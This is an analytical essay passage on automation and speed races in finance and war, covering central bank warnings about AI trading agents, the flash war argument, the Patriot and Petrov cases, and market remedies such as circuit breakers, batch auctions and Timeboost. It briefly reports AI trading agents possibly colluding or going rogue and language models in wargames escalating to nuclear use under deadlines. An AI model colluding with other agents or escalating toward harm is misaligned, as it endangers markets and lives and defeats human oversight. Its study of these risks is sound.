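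St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, reports that traders expect to keep their jobs for a while because agents could go rogue and human relationships are valuable. Traders have an obvious interest in believing this, but they also know what their firms are using.

Official warnings mainly concern future risks. In April 2026, the Bank of England told a parliamentary committee in its *Response to TSC Inquiry Report on AI in Financial Services* that firms had not yet adopted agents in a way that would create systemic risk, but that the risks could grow rapidly.

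In a June speech, *Agents of change*, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though this "could change quickly" (Breeden, 2026). Agents that responded to the same triggers in the same way could make prices swing more in a crisis. She asked whether markets need a kill switch to limit or stop trading if faulty AI caused a meltdown, and whether designers could build public goals into the agents. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, on simulations to find out which features of agents lead to herding.

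Breeden also thought it unrealistic for a person to check everything an agent does, and said existing rules weren't written with autonomous agents in mind. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, saw this as a possible change of direction for the Bank, which had insisted for years that its existing rules were enough.

Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has also become more specific about the danger. In *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024) asked whether AI models could make the financial system less stable. In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time, according to the journalist Les Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported that by November 2026 he was warning that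 autonomous trading agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten the supply of liquidity. This warning was about what agents could do, so it is compatible with his 2025 statement about current risk.

In its assessment later that month, the committee also considered agents that react to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). But the summary of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) links the growing sophistication of agents mainly to cyberattacks and operational failures. Breeden had likewise called cyber risk her most immediate concern.

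American officials also worry about AI. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports that 87% of the people the Federal Reserve surveyed for its November stability report named AI as an important risk. The concerns it lists are cyberattacks, complicated borrowing to pay for AI, and a fall in share prices if AI companies earn less than investors hope. An AI run is not among them, so the 87% figure is not strong support for fears of one.

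Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, did describe a run in his own speech that month, warning that AI agents working for ordinary bank customers could speed up withdrawals and overwhelm traditional safeguards. A customer who decides on Friday night to move her savings may not get around to it before Monday, which gives the bank a weekend to find cash or a buyer. An agent could move the money within seconds. That speed raises the chance that someone who wants to withdraw does so in time, which is very close to what Danielsson and Uthemann model. This effect doesn't require the agents to compete with each other.

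### Could agents steady a market?

AI agents might also prevent runs. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to absorb small shocks, and in their model more precise information prevents needless withdrawals from a sound system. The LLM investors in the European Central Bank experiment never redeemed when the economy was strong. If agents had different goals and information, some would buy while others sold.

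However, variety doesn't automatically make a market safer. The LLMs that disagreed were hard to predict, and private information made them act more alike. If their information is good, acting alike helps when the fund is sound but does harm when the fund is in trouble and could still survive a partial withdrawal.

The ten funds might run even if their agents knew exactly what the bonds would pay. An agent that knows the bonds will pay $10 million still does better to sell if it expects the other funds to sell and its own bank to call in the loan. A fund with the same knowledge but no debts and spare cash can instead buy another fund's bonds for $6 million and wait for them to pay out in full.

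## Automated weapons and the argument about a flash war

Armies, like investors in a run, may act early because they fear that others will act first. If both sides let machines decide when to fire, fighting could start or spread before any leader has chosen it. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, calls this a "flash war", by analogy with the Flash Crash. In Foreign Policy (2018) he pointed out that exchanges can halt trading in a share whose price moves too quickly, but battlefields have no such safeguard. Nobody has recorded a flash war, so the evidence comes from accidents with automated air defences, a false alarm and a few wargames.

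### How the fighting would escalate

An autonomous weapon can choose and attack targets without further human action once someone has switched it on. Some defensive weapons already come close to this, such as the Phalanx gun on American warships. It is a last-ditch defence, so a sailor who had to approve each shot might do so too late. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) warns that human supervisors could become a liability as reaction times shrink.

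Altmann and Sauer (2017) set out the argument in most detail in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*. Both belong to a committee of researchers who campaign for limits on such weapons. They start from the fact that a remotely piloted drone has to send images to an operator and wait for an order, while an autonomous drone can shoot during that wait. Once one side removes the operator, the other has a reason to do the same.

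Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, said in 2016 that the United States would delegate authority to machines only where events move faster than people can react, as in cyber warfare. But he conceded that a rival might delegate more, and that the United States would then have to decide how to compete. The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez quotes him asking more bluntly how the country would respond if its rivals' machines made bad decisions but made them faster.

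Suppose two such rivals station swarms of armed drones close together during a crisis. A swarm that waits to confirm an attack may not survive it, so its software has to dodge or shoot back within a fraction of a second. Altmann and Sauer suggest that the software might mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame. If the first swarm then fires, the other swarm correctly detects the shots and fires back, and the first swarm's sensors register a real attack that appears to confirm the false alarm.

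Two opposing armies could not have rehearsed how their automated weapons would react to each other, because neither has the other's software. Altmann and Sauer compare this interaction to that of two booksellers' pricing programs on Amazon, which reacted to each other in 2011 until an out-of-print biology textbook was priced at $23.7 million. Nobody bought the book, and one of the sellers eventually intervened.

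Testing one side's weapons isn't enough to predict whether an exchange of fire will escalate. Suppose country A's weapons fire 1.5 shots for every shot they receive, and country B's fire 0.5. If B fires 100 shots, A replies with 150 and B with 75, and the exchange dies out. If B's weapons fire 0.8 shots instead, B answers A's 150 with 120, and each further round is 20% bigger than the last. The exchange grows if the product of the two rates is more than 1, and A knows only its own rate.

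These numbers are invented, and real weapons would run out of ammunition. But they illustrate a distinction that the argument tends to blur, between the settings, which determine whether the exchange grows, and speed, which determines how long leaders have to stop it. Ten rounds of 20% growth multiply the firing by about six. That takes 20 seconds if each round lasts two seconds, but ten hours if each round lasts an hour, which gives leaders time to call each other.

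### Armies and trading firms

Being first is rewarded in close combat, as it is in markets, because the slower drone may not get to shoot. The advantage is smaller with slower weapons. If a missile takes 20 minutes to arrive, an army gains almost nothing by deciding one second sooner. Altmann and Sauer accept that some situations would leave commanders a few minutes to think, and that their mechanism requires both sides to have autonomous weapons.

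Armies have less opportunity than trading firms to learn how their automated systems behave against those of rivals. Trading programs interact every day, so a firm can see how its program behaves among the others and fix it, whereas rival armies' weapons may first interact during a crisis.

Markets also have ways of limiting damage that armies lack. In the Flash Crash, exchanges could pause trading and cancel the most extreme trades, but rival armies have no authority above them to halt the fighting, and a sunk ship can't be restored. A low price also helps end a crash by attracting buyers, whereas an attack gives the other side a reason to retaliate.

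However, governments have far stronger reasons to hold back than trading firms do, because a government that fires by mistake may start a war it doesn't want. A firm that sends an order too late usually gets nothing worse than a failure message, so it may as well try every time. Altmann and Sauer acknowledge that commanders also have a selfish reason to keep people in charge, since fast weapons could kill their own troops before anyone could intervene.

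How long this restraint would last in a crisis depends on what each side expects to happen if it waits. A government that could still defend itself after a first strike has time to be cautious, but one that expects to lose all its drones in the first minute may decide that waiting is riskier than acting quickly.

### The Patriot accidents of 2003

The most useful real cases involve the Patriot, an American air defence system that detects incoming missiles and aircraft by radar and fires missiles at them. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

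*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) includes an account of the automatic mode's origin. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory whose work on the Patriot goes back more than 35 years. A contractor's engineer told him that the logic came from Safeguard, an earlier system for defending against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where much more can be mistaken for a target.

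During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and probably stopped every one. They also shot down two allied jets, killing three people. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the 30 days of fighting, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon. The two mistakes were an error rate of about 0.005% per flight, but they made up 18% of the 11 Patriot engagements, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

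The first jet was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radar missile flying straight at the crew. The system sent an electronic identification request and received no reply, most likely because a power failure had disabled the jet's transponder without the aircrew knowing. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

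If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). But their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had spent little time on false alarms. The inquiry also listed many causes unrelated to speed. The computer's criteria for such missiles were so broad that a jet coming in to land could meet them. The crew's communications equipment was still on its way from America, and their system lacked the codes for a second method of identification.

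After this accident, commanders put the launchers on standby so that somebody would take a second look before any missile left. On 2 April, by Hawley's account, radar interference created the track of a ballistic missile that didn't exist. An officer gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the crews should prepare. But their systems were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor looked for a ballistic missile, found an American F/A-18 instead, and destroyed it. (A press report in the AI Incident Database gives a different version from US Central Command, in which a battery mistook the jet itself for a missile.)

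The commanders had added a pause, but it failed because the officer didn't know, or forgot, what would happen when it ended. The Air Force then barred Patriot crews from firing at anything without its permission. Hawley says this took the Patriot "out of the fight", because a ballistic missile may arrive before the crew gets permission to fire. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that the crews needed to stop.

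The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. Hawley doubts this is enough. In his experience, officials would declare that people were in control even if that meant little more than "a warm body" at the console. He also thinks people are very bad at watching a machine for hours and then stepping in at the right second.

The accidents are therefore good evidence that a person at the controls may fail to stop an automated mistake, but much weaker evidence about a flash war. The Patriot crews were in a real speed race against incoming missiles, although the crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide and had learned not to use it. No automated system shot back at the batteries. In a separate incident, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and attacked it, but that didn't set off a chain of replies either. Britain and the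 United States were allies and shared their records to investigate the Tornado's loss.

### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he didn't trust the new system. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the warnings.

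Altmann and Sauer report that both superpowers received false warnings several times, and that each time people checked and held back. They had time because a ballistic missile takes 10 to 30 minutes to arrive. Petrov had only a few minutes more than the Patriot crew, who had learned to trust their computer, but he felt free to doubt his. Extra time does little good if people can't check a warning or aren't allowed to disbelieve it.

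The argument shouldn't rest too heavily on Petrov, though. People remember him because he was right, and an officer who dismissed a real attack for the same reasons would have been disastrously wrong. Even if he had passed the warning on, his superiors would still have had to decide what to do. A programmer could have set a computer to treat any attack of only five missiles as a likely false alarm, but only if they had anticipated that case.

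### What wargames have found

RAND, an American research institute, tested some of these ideas in a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a study of conventional conflicts. The players could choose how much freedom to give their autonomous systems. RAND reports that the speed of these systems led to unintended escalation.

To show resolve, the players also changed how autonomous their systems were. This is worrying because a government that switches its weapons to automatic gives up some of the time in which it could change its mind. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate. It also found that crewed weapons may deter an attacker better than uncrewed ones.

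A single game can reveal a route to war that planners had missed. Yuna Wong, the study's lead author, says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that a good game leads players to new insights. But one game can't show how likely the route is, since other players might have made other choices. It also can't show what would have happened in the same crisis with slower weapons, and the flash war argument depends on that comparison.

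Newer simulations use AI models as the players, which makes games easy to repeat. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three large language models act as the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, 12 of which had a deadline. Time pressure seemed to have a large effect. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its open-ended games against the other models but only a third of those with deadlines, while GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games and 75% of those with deadlines. One model that had been passive without a deadline was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat at the deadline.

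The deadlines in Payne's games, however, were part of the story, like a treaty expiring on Friday. Both sides chose their moves at the same time each turn, so neither could gain by thinking faster, and there was no speed race. The games with deadlines also had different plots from those without, and each pair of models met only six times. The models may have been responding to the plots as much as to the deadlines.

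League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, give another reason for caution. They work at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and had read that AI players nearly always escalate. By their account, Payne's players used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games. But when League and Dawson put AI players in charge of two nuclear powers with a border dispute, the players avoided war, and did so again when one side had more nuclear weapons. The players started using nuclear weapons only when that side received an explicit instruction to settle the dispute on its own terms.

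League and Dawson therefore suspect that the escalation comes from the goals a game sets rather than from the models. They ran each version only a few times, and their players could also invent their own moves while Payne's chose from a list, so they can't say which difference mattered. They propose a few hundred further games to find out. Those games would vary goals and moves but not reaction speed, so they wouldn't test the flash war argument directly.

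*Strategic competition in the age of AI* (Black, Eken and colleagues, 2024), a broader RAND study, describes deep uncertainty about AI's effects as one of its most important findings. The evidence on a flash war also seems deeply uncertain.

### Automation that gives leaders more time

Critics of the flash war argument reply that faster machines can slow a crisis down by giving leaders more time to decide. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, criticizes writers on the subject for dwelling on the risks and neglecting the benefits of processing more information. Suppose a missile will land in 20 minutes. If analysts need 12 minutes to work out whether the warning is real, the president has eight minutes left to decide. If software cuts the analysis to two minutes, the president has 18.

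The Tornado case supports this reply, because a better picture of the airspace would probably have saved the jet. But the extra minutes help only if the analysis is reliable and the government uses them to think rather than to launch sooner.

Governments can also automate defence without automating escalation. A ship's gun that shoots down an incoming missile destroys only the missile. In the example of countries A and B, the other side then has no new shots to answer, so a country can make the gun as fast as it likes without escalating the exchange. The loop occurs only with weapons that shoot back at the attacker, so a person's approval matters most for those.

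This line is harder to maintain in practice than in theory. Altmann and Sauer point out that some defensive systems already fire automatically at the source of an attack. A commander whose ships keep coming under fire will want to destroy the launchers as well as the missiles, and the launchers may move within minutes.

Critics point out that armies have used automated defences for decades without a flash war. This is mildly reassuring, but the argument about a flash war concerns two rivals whose autonomous weapons face each other in a crisis with permission to attack, which has rarely happened. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a roundtable on AI and nuclear weapons, treats speed as only one of several sources of danger and suggests that the risks may change as people gain experience with AI. However, armies would rather avoid the crises that would give them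 experience of this particular risk.

### Agreements on human control

Altmann and Sauer want a binding treaty that bans weapons that make life-and-death decisions without people. Countries have discussed such weapons since 2013 under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and by 2017, 19 governments had called for a ban. Progress has been slow, partly because the convention's members decide by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks, with Russia, North Korea and Belarus against. The convention's expert group had until a review conference in 2026 to propose the elements of an agreement.

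A treaty would be hard to enforce because a remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one can look identical. The difference may be a single software setting that the owner can change back minutes after an inspection. Altmann and Sauer propose putting a tamper-proof recorder in every such weapon to store what its sensors detected and what its operators ordered. If one country suspected another of breaking the treaty, inspectors could examine the records. Inspectors would arrive much too late to stop a flash war, but the risk of being caught might discourage countries from preparing for one.

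A rule that only requires a person to approve each attack might not help much either, since the crew that shot down the Tornado would have satisfied it. A useful rule would have to cover how long that person has to decide, what information they can see and whether their training allows them to say no. These are harder to write into a treaty.

Governments have found it easier to agree on nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France said in 2022 that they would keep people in control of every step critical to a decision to use them. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control that decision. These are political promises without inspections. But they are easy to keep, because a country that can still retaliate after an attack gains almost nothing by letting a computer launch first.

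They also leave out Altmann and Sauer's greatest worry, which begins with conventional weapons. A swarm of small drones might damage the radars or command posts that a nuclear force depends on. Even a president with full control of the nuclear weapons could then face a decision that machines had forced within seconds. Altmann and Sauer considered an agreement among the leading powers to keep swarms apart and not target nuclear weapons, but thought countries would probably refuse because it would mean giving up too much military power.

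## Attempts to slow the race

Stock exchanges have tried several remedies for speed races. Most of these either remove the reward for being first or limit the damage once trouble starts, but not both.

### Price bands and trading halts

A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically halts activity when a threshold is crossed. A five-second halt helped to end the fall in E-mini futures in 2010, but no similar rule protected individual shares on every exchange, and some sold for a penny. According to the SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility*, American regulators approved trading halts for single shares in June 2010 and a more precise system, called limit up-limit down, in May 2012.

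Under this system, exchanges calculate a share's average price over the previous five minutes and allow trades only within a band around it. For the most heavily traded shares, the band is usually 5% either way. If a share has averaged $100, nobody can trade it below $95 or above $105. If trading can't resume inside the band within 15 seconds, the exchanges pause trading in that share for five minutes. The band moves with the average, so a price can still fall a long way, but not in a few milliseconds.

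The bands prevent trades like the most absurd ones of 2010, but they don't reduce the reward for being first, because a stale quote is usually wrong by only a fraction of a percent, well inside the band. They would also allow many sub-second price jumps, since those Golub and colleagues studied averaged 2.45%.

Regulators also revised the rules for market-wide trading halts. Trading in all American shares now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. The market closes for the day if the fall reaches 20%.

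### The morning of 24 August 2015

These rules had their first severe test on the morning of Monday, August 24, 2015, when investors were worried about the Chinese economy. The fullest account is the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), whose main findings also appear in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. SPY, the fund that tracks the S&P 500, opened 5.2% below Friday's close and was down 7.8% by 9:35. By 9:40 it was back above its opening price. In the first 15 minutes, more than a fifth of the companies in the index fell at least 10% below their Friday prices.

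Exchanges halted trading 1,278 times on August 24, 2015, according to the SEC counts in InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these halts, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that trade like shares, an average of more than three each. The other 220 were mainly in company shares. About 80% of exchange-traded products had no halts.

Market makers value a fund by adding up the prices of the shares it owns, but that morning they couldn't see many of those prices. The New York Stock Exchange opens some shares partly by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35 it had opened trading in only 38% of the S&P 500 companies it lists. Market makers who had to guess a fund's value offered to trade much less of it. The number of orders for exchange-traded products waiting near the market price was more than 90% below normal.

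The price bands added to the confusion. If a fund's opening auction produced no trade, exchanges centred its band on the midpoint between the opening bid and ask. Suppose a fund closed at $50 on Friday and opened on Monday with a bid of $20 and an ask of $48. The midpoint is $34, so a 10% band runs from $30.60 to $37.40. A reasonable bid of $45 is above the band, so the rule halts trading because the price is returning to normal.

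The exchanges later found that most halts had occurred in securities with no trade in the opening auction. A new rule for setting the first band took effect in July 2016, according to the SEC. Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca rules partly responsible for August ETF rout, SEC says* reports that NYSE Arca, the exchange that lists many of these funds, had its own narrow limits on reopening prices, which slowed the funds' recovery and may have caused further delays. One critic in InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* said that the five-minute pauses were not always long enough for the underlying markets to settle, so some thinly traded shares and funds were soon halted again.

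Meanwhile, the market-wide halt didn't trigger. The shares that SPY owned had lost 8% of their value at the latest traded prices, but the official index never showed a fall of more than 5.2%. The safety system itself had a feedback delay, because the index still used Friday's prices for companies whose shares hadn't opened in New York. If half an index by value has fallen 8% and the other half is still counted at Friday's prices, the index shows a fall of only 4%.

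It isn't clear that a market-wide halt would have helped, because prices were already recovering within ten minutes. The halts in individual funds were only partly to blame for the bad prices, since order books were thin before most of the halts began. Still, a halt works badly when it stops trading in something people need in order to price something else. Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016) adds that the exchanges' inconsistent responses made the turmoil worse, and that they later agreed on common procedures.

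### Rushing to sell before a halt

On 4 January 2016, China introduced a trading halt for its whole stock market. If an index of 300 large companies moved 5%, trading would stop for 15 minutes, and if it moved 7%, the market would close for the day. The index fell by 7% that day and again on 7 January, when the market closed about two minutes after trading had resumed from the first halt. Regulators suspended the rule that evening.

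A trading halt that investors expect may create a speed race. Suppose an investor needs to raise cash by tonight. Selling slowly over the afternoon would save her $5,000 compared with selling at once, but if the market closes before she finishes, she will miss a loan payment and lose $50,000. She should sell at once if she thinks the chance of a closure is above about 9%. Her sale pushes the price closer to the threshold for a halt, which gives other investors the same reason to hurry. Economists call this the magnet effect, and it resembles the run among the ten funds.

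Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in a 1994 model that an approaching trading halt can make people trade earlier and so increase volatility. The evidence from real markets is mixed. *The magnet effect of price limits* (Cho, Russell and colleagues, 2003) studied Taiwan, where rules limited how far a share's price could move in a day. Prices clearly accelerated as they approached the upper limit, but there was only weak evidence of this at the lower limit, where a rush to sell would appear. *On the magnet effect of price limits* (Abad and Pascual, 2007) did not find this effect in Spain. A share that reached its limit there went into a short auction, so traders had much less reason to fear being unable to trade.

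The magnet effect is difficult to measure because whatever moved a price close to its limit may keep moving it. Bad news that has pushed a share down 6% may push it down another 1% whether or not a halt is coming. In China, people could have been selling that week because the currency was weakening or because a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire.

The design of the Chinese rule probably made matters worse, however. After the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would lock investors in until the next day. In the United States, the first and second thresholds are six points apart, and reaching the second doesn't close the market for the day. American shares hit the first threshold, 7%, on four days in March 2020, during the panic over COVID-19, but never reached the second, 13%. This is reassuring, although four days are too few to draw a firm conclusion.

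### A coil of fibre

IEX, an American stock exchange, tried to reduce the reward for speed by sending everyone's orders through 38 miles of coiled fibre-optic cable, which delays them by 350 microseconds.

The coil mainly protects pegged orders, whose prices IEX adjusts automatically as prices change on other exchanges. Suppose an investor has a pegged order to buy at $10.00, and prices elsewhere fall to $9.90. A sniper's order to sell to her at $10.00 enters the coil 50 microseconds after the fall and comes out 350 microseconds later. The price data IEX receives from other exchanges doesn't go through the coil, so if IEX takes 200 microseconds to detect the fall, it lowers her price to $9.90 before the sniper's order arrives.

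A market maker with an ordinary quote gets no such protection. Its message to cancel the quote goes through the same coil as the sniper's order, so the delay doesn't change which arrives first. The 350-microsecond delay also does little to limit damage in a crash. Johnson points out that it is less than a millionth of the length of the Flash Crash.

A delay for only some traders has a much bigger effect. If an exchange delays orders that take quotes but not messages that cancel them, a market maker has 350 microseconds to cancel a stale quote before a sniper can take it. It must still be fast enough to cancel within that time, but beating a sniper by another five microseconds gains it nothing. In the model of five firms and one stale quote, the market maker would always cancel in time and sniping would be unprofitable.

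The drawback of exempting market makers from a delay is that their quotes become less reliable. When a pension fund buys shares on several exchanges at once, a market maker on the delayed exchange may see the other purchases and cancel its quote before the fund's order goes through. Chen, Foley and colleagues (2017) found signs of this in *The Value of a Millisecond*, which studied TSX Alpha, a Canadian exchange that delayed most orders by a few milliseconds but let some market makers' orders through immediately. Market makers on Alpha did better, but trading conditions in the Canadian market as a whole got worse.

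The results for IEX were more encouraging. Edwin Hu, then an economist at the SEC, studied shares as they began trading on IEX as a full exchange in 2016 and found that market quality improved. But becoming a full exchange also meant that traders elsewhere could no longer ignore IEX's best prices, so the delay may not explain all of the improvement. Johnson's larger question, what would happen if many exchanges added delays of different lengths, is much harder to answer from one exchange's record.

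### Trading in batches

Frequent batch auctions are aimed more directly at the reward for speed. Budish, Cramton and Shim, who proposed them, want exchanges to collect orders over a short interval, perhaps 100 milliseconds, instead of processing them one at a time. The exchange would keep the orders hidden during the interval, then find the price at which supply meets demand and execute all matching trades at that price. If there weren't enough shares for everyone willing to pay exactly that price, it would divide them in proportion to order size.

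Suppose one firm needs 100 microseconds to react to news and its rival needs 200. In a continuous market, the faster firm would win every time. If auctions are held every 100 milliseconds instead, it has an advantage only when news arrives between 100 and 200 microseconds before the next auction. If the news arrives earlier, both firms get their orders in, and if it arrives later, neither does. That window is 100 of the 100,000 microseconds between auctions, so the faster firm has an advantage for only 0.1% of news.

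| Time between auctions | Share of news for which a 100-microsecond lead helps | Average wait for the next auction |
|---|---|---|
| None (continuous trading) | 100% | None |
| 1 millisecond | 10% | 0.5 milliseconds |
| 100 milliseconds | 0.1% | 50 milliseconds |
| 1 second | 0.01% | 0.5 seconds |
| 5 seconds | 0.002% | 2.5 seconds |

The auction also leads snipers who want the same stale quote to compete by raising their bids instead of buying faster machines. In the contract news example, a market maker was still offering 100 shares at $10.01 after their value had risen to $10.20. If two firms bid for them in the same auction, a bid of $10.05 loses to one of $10.06, so each firm has a reason to bid higher until the price is close to $10.20. The market maker then sells its shares for roughly what they are worth, and the snipers are left with little profit.

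### What batching costs

The main objection to batch auctions, shown in the last column of the table, is that nobody can trade between auctions, so no new price can form and someone who urgently needs to sell has to wait. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* argues that this makes them a poor general replacement for continuous trading. *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026), by the same author, presents a model that also counts the uncertainty about whether an order will be filled. In a simulation of 20,000 traders, continuous trading on a public order book left them 52% better off overall than batch auctions did.

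How much the wait matters depends on its length. The survey cites a model by Du and Zhu in which, when news is unpredictable, the best trading frequency is much higher than the frequency of the news. In the largest London shares, news worth racing for came about once a minute. Auctions every 100 milliseconds would be 600 times as frequent, so this objection seems stronger against auctions that are several seconds or minutes apart. People trading shares for a pension fund would hardly notice a wait of 50 milliseconds.

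*From Walras' auctioneer to continuous time double auctions* (2015) raises a different problem, that short auctions would do little to stabilize prices. In its theory of continuous trading, the effect of an order on the price grows with the square root of its size. If an order for 100 shares moves the price by one cent, an order for one share moves it by a tenth of a cent. Batching changes this only for very small orders, making their effect proportional to their size, so the single share would move the price by a hundredth of a cent.

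But this improvement applies only to orders smaller than the amount the market normally trades between auctions. A market that trades 20,000 contracts a minute trades about 33 in 100 milliseconds. The 75,000-contract order in the Flash Crash would have been far too large to benefit, even split into pieces. The theory implies that auctions would need to be about an hour apart to help much, and traders would then probably deal privately between them.

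Batch auctions might still steady prices by curbing sniping and so deepening the market, as Budish and his co-authors expect. The square-root theory doesn't rule this out, but nobody has tested either prediction in a crash. Unlike a continuous market, an auction also gives traders a moment to respond before a large order executes, although 100 milliseconds is long enough only for machines.

### Auctions in Europe and Taiwan

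The major exchanges have not adopted the proposal, according to *Minimalist Market Design* (2024), although some venues run something similar. Turquoise, a trading platform owned by the London Stock Exchange, holds auctions at random moments every few seconds. European venues of this kind grew quickly after 2018, when new rules limited trading in "dark pools", where orders are hidden.

Most of these European auctions depend on the continuous market they were supposed to improve. The European Securities and Markets Authority found in 2019 that 99.9% of orders in them took their prices from elsewhere. About 80% of orders traded at the midpoint between the best bid and ask in the continuous market. Snipers may find it harder to profit inside such an auction, but firms still race in the continuous market that supplies its prices.

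Taiwan offers a better test because its whole stock market used auctions. Between 2010 and 2014, it shortened the interval between auctions from 25 seconds to five, which improved the market overall but had mixed effects on how accurately shares were priced. On 23 March 2020, it switched to continuous trading during the day but kept auctions for the open and close. The Taiwan Stock Exchange explained that the other major markets traded continuously. It also kept a circuit breaker that postpones trading in a share if the next price would be more than 3.5% from its average price over the previous five minutes.

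Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reports that the number of waiting orders more than doubled and spreads narrowed after the switch to continuous trading. Citadel Securities has a strong interest in continuous trading because it is one of the world's largest high-speed market makers. Lee, Riccò and Wang (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, also found benefits, mainly for small and medium-sized companies, whose shares became easier to trade and more accurately priced. The share prices of large companies became only slightly more accurate. Faster traders took more of the gains, while individual investors in smaller companies lost more.

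Other evidence is closer to what Budish and his colleagues would predict. After the switch, market makers lost substantially more to better-informed traders, and savings elsewhere offset only part of these losses. Trading volume rose, probably because of latency arbitrage. These results are hard to reconcile fully with the reports of narrower spreads.

All of these comparisons are harder to make because Taiwan made the switch on the day American share prices reached their pandemic low. Markets around the world then became calmer, which would have brought market makers back to Taiwan whatever the rules were. The old auctions were also five seconds apart, 50 times the 100-millisecond interval in the example. The switch is therefore good evidence that slow auctions have drawbacks, particularly for smaller companies, but weak evidence about fast ones.

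### Selling a head start

An exchange could also sell the advantage of being first rather than remove it. Arbitrum, a blockchain network that runs on top of a larger blockchain, Ethereum, has done this since 17 April 2025 with a system called Timeboost. A blockchain is a shared public record of transactions that nobody can easily alter. On Arbitrum, a single service called the sequencer decides the order of transactions.

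Before Timeboost, Arbitrum's sequencer processed transactions in the order they arrived. Random network delays made it hard for traders to be sure of arriving first, so many sent copies of the same transaction and hoped that one would succeed. The others failed but still cost fees and took up space. Most of the money at stake came from arbitrage between Arbitrum's markets and ordinary cryptocurrency exchanges such as Binance.

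Timeboost works as follows:

1. Traders send in secret bids for one minute of fast access. Bidding closes 15 seconds before that minute begins.
2. The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If the top bids are $30 and $20, the winner pays $20.
3. For that minute, the sequencer processes the winner's transactions as soon as they arrive and delays everyone else's by 200 milliseconds.

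In theory, firms should then spend money on bids instead of on speed and useless copies. Capponi and Zhu (2025), in *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races*, tested this by comparing Arbitrum with four similar networks from February to June 2025. After Timeboost began, bursts of identical transactions sent within two seconds became less common on Arbitrum than on the other networks, while Arbitrum's revenue rose. In a separate analysis of Arbitrum alone, the number of copies fell by roughly 36% to 44%, depending on which other factors the analysis accounted for.

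Only one of the five networks adopted Timeboost, so anything else that changed on Arbitrum that spring could have affected the result. The comparison also covers only the first two months.

Messias and Ferreira Torres (2025), in *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization*, followed Timeboost until April 2026 and reached a much gloomier conclusion. Three firms won 99.74% of the auctions. About 30% of fast-lane transactions, nearly 15 million, failed. Across Arbitrum, the failure rate fell only slightly, from 13.83% before Timeboost to 12.61% afterwards. They argue that the wasteful messages mostly moved into the fast lane.

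The two studies measured different things, so both could be right. Traders may send fewer identical copies but still send many transactions that fail for other reasons. But the overall failure rate barely changed, and it is the better measure if the aim was to stop wasting the network's capacity.

Buying the fast lane in advance is also a gamble, because nobody knows how much prices will move in the next minute. *TimeBoost* (Mamageishvili, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) compared bids with estimated profits in August 2025. For the two largest bidders, Wintermute and Selini Capital, the correlation between a minute's winning bid and its profit was only about 0.3 (a perfect match would be 1). Over half-hour periods it rose above 0.8, so bidders could recognise a busy period but not the profitable minutes within it. The result is more convincing because it is unflattering to Arbitrum, and Mamageishvili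 works for Offchain Labs, the company that developed it.

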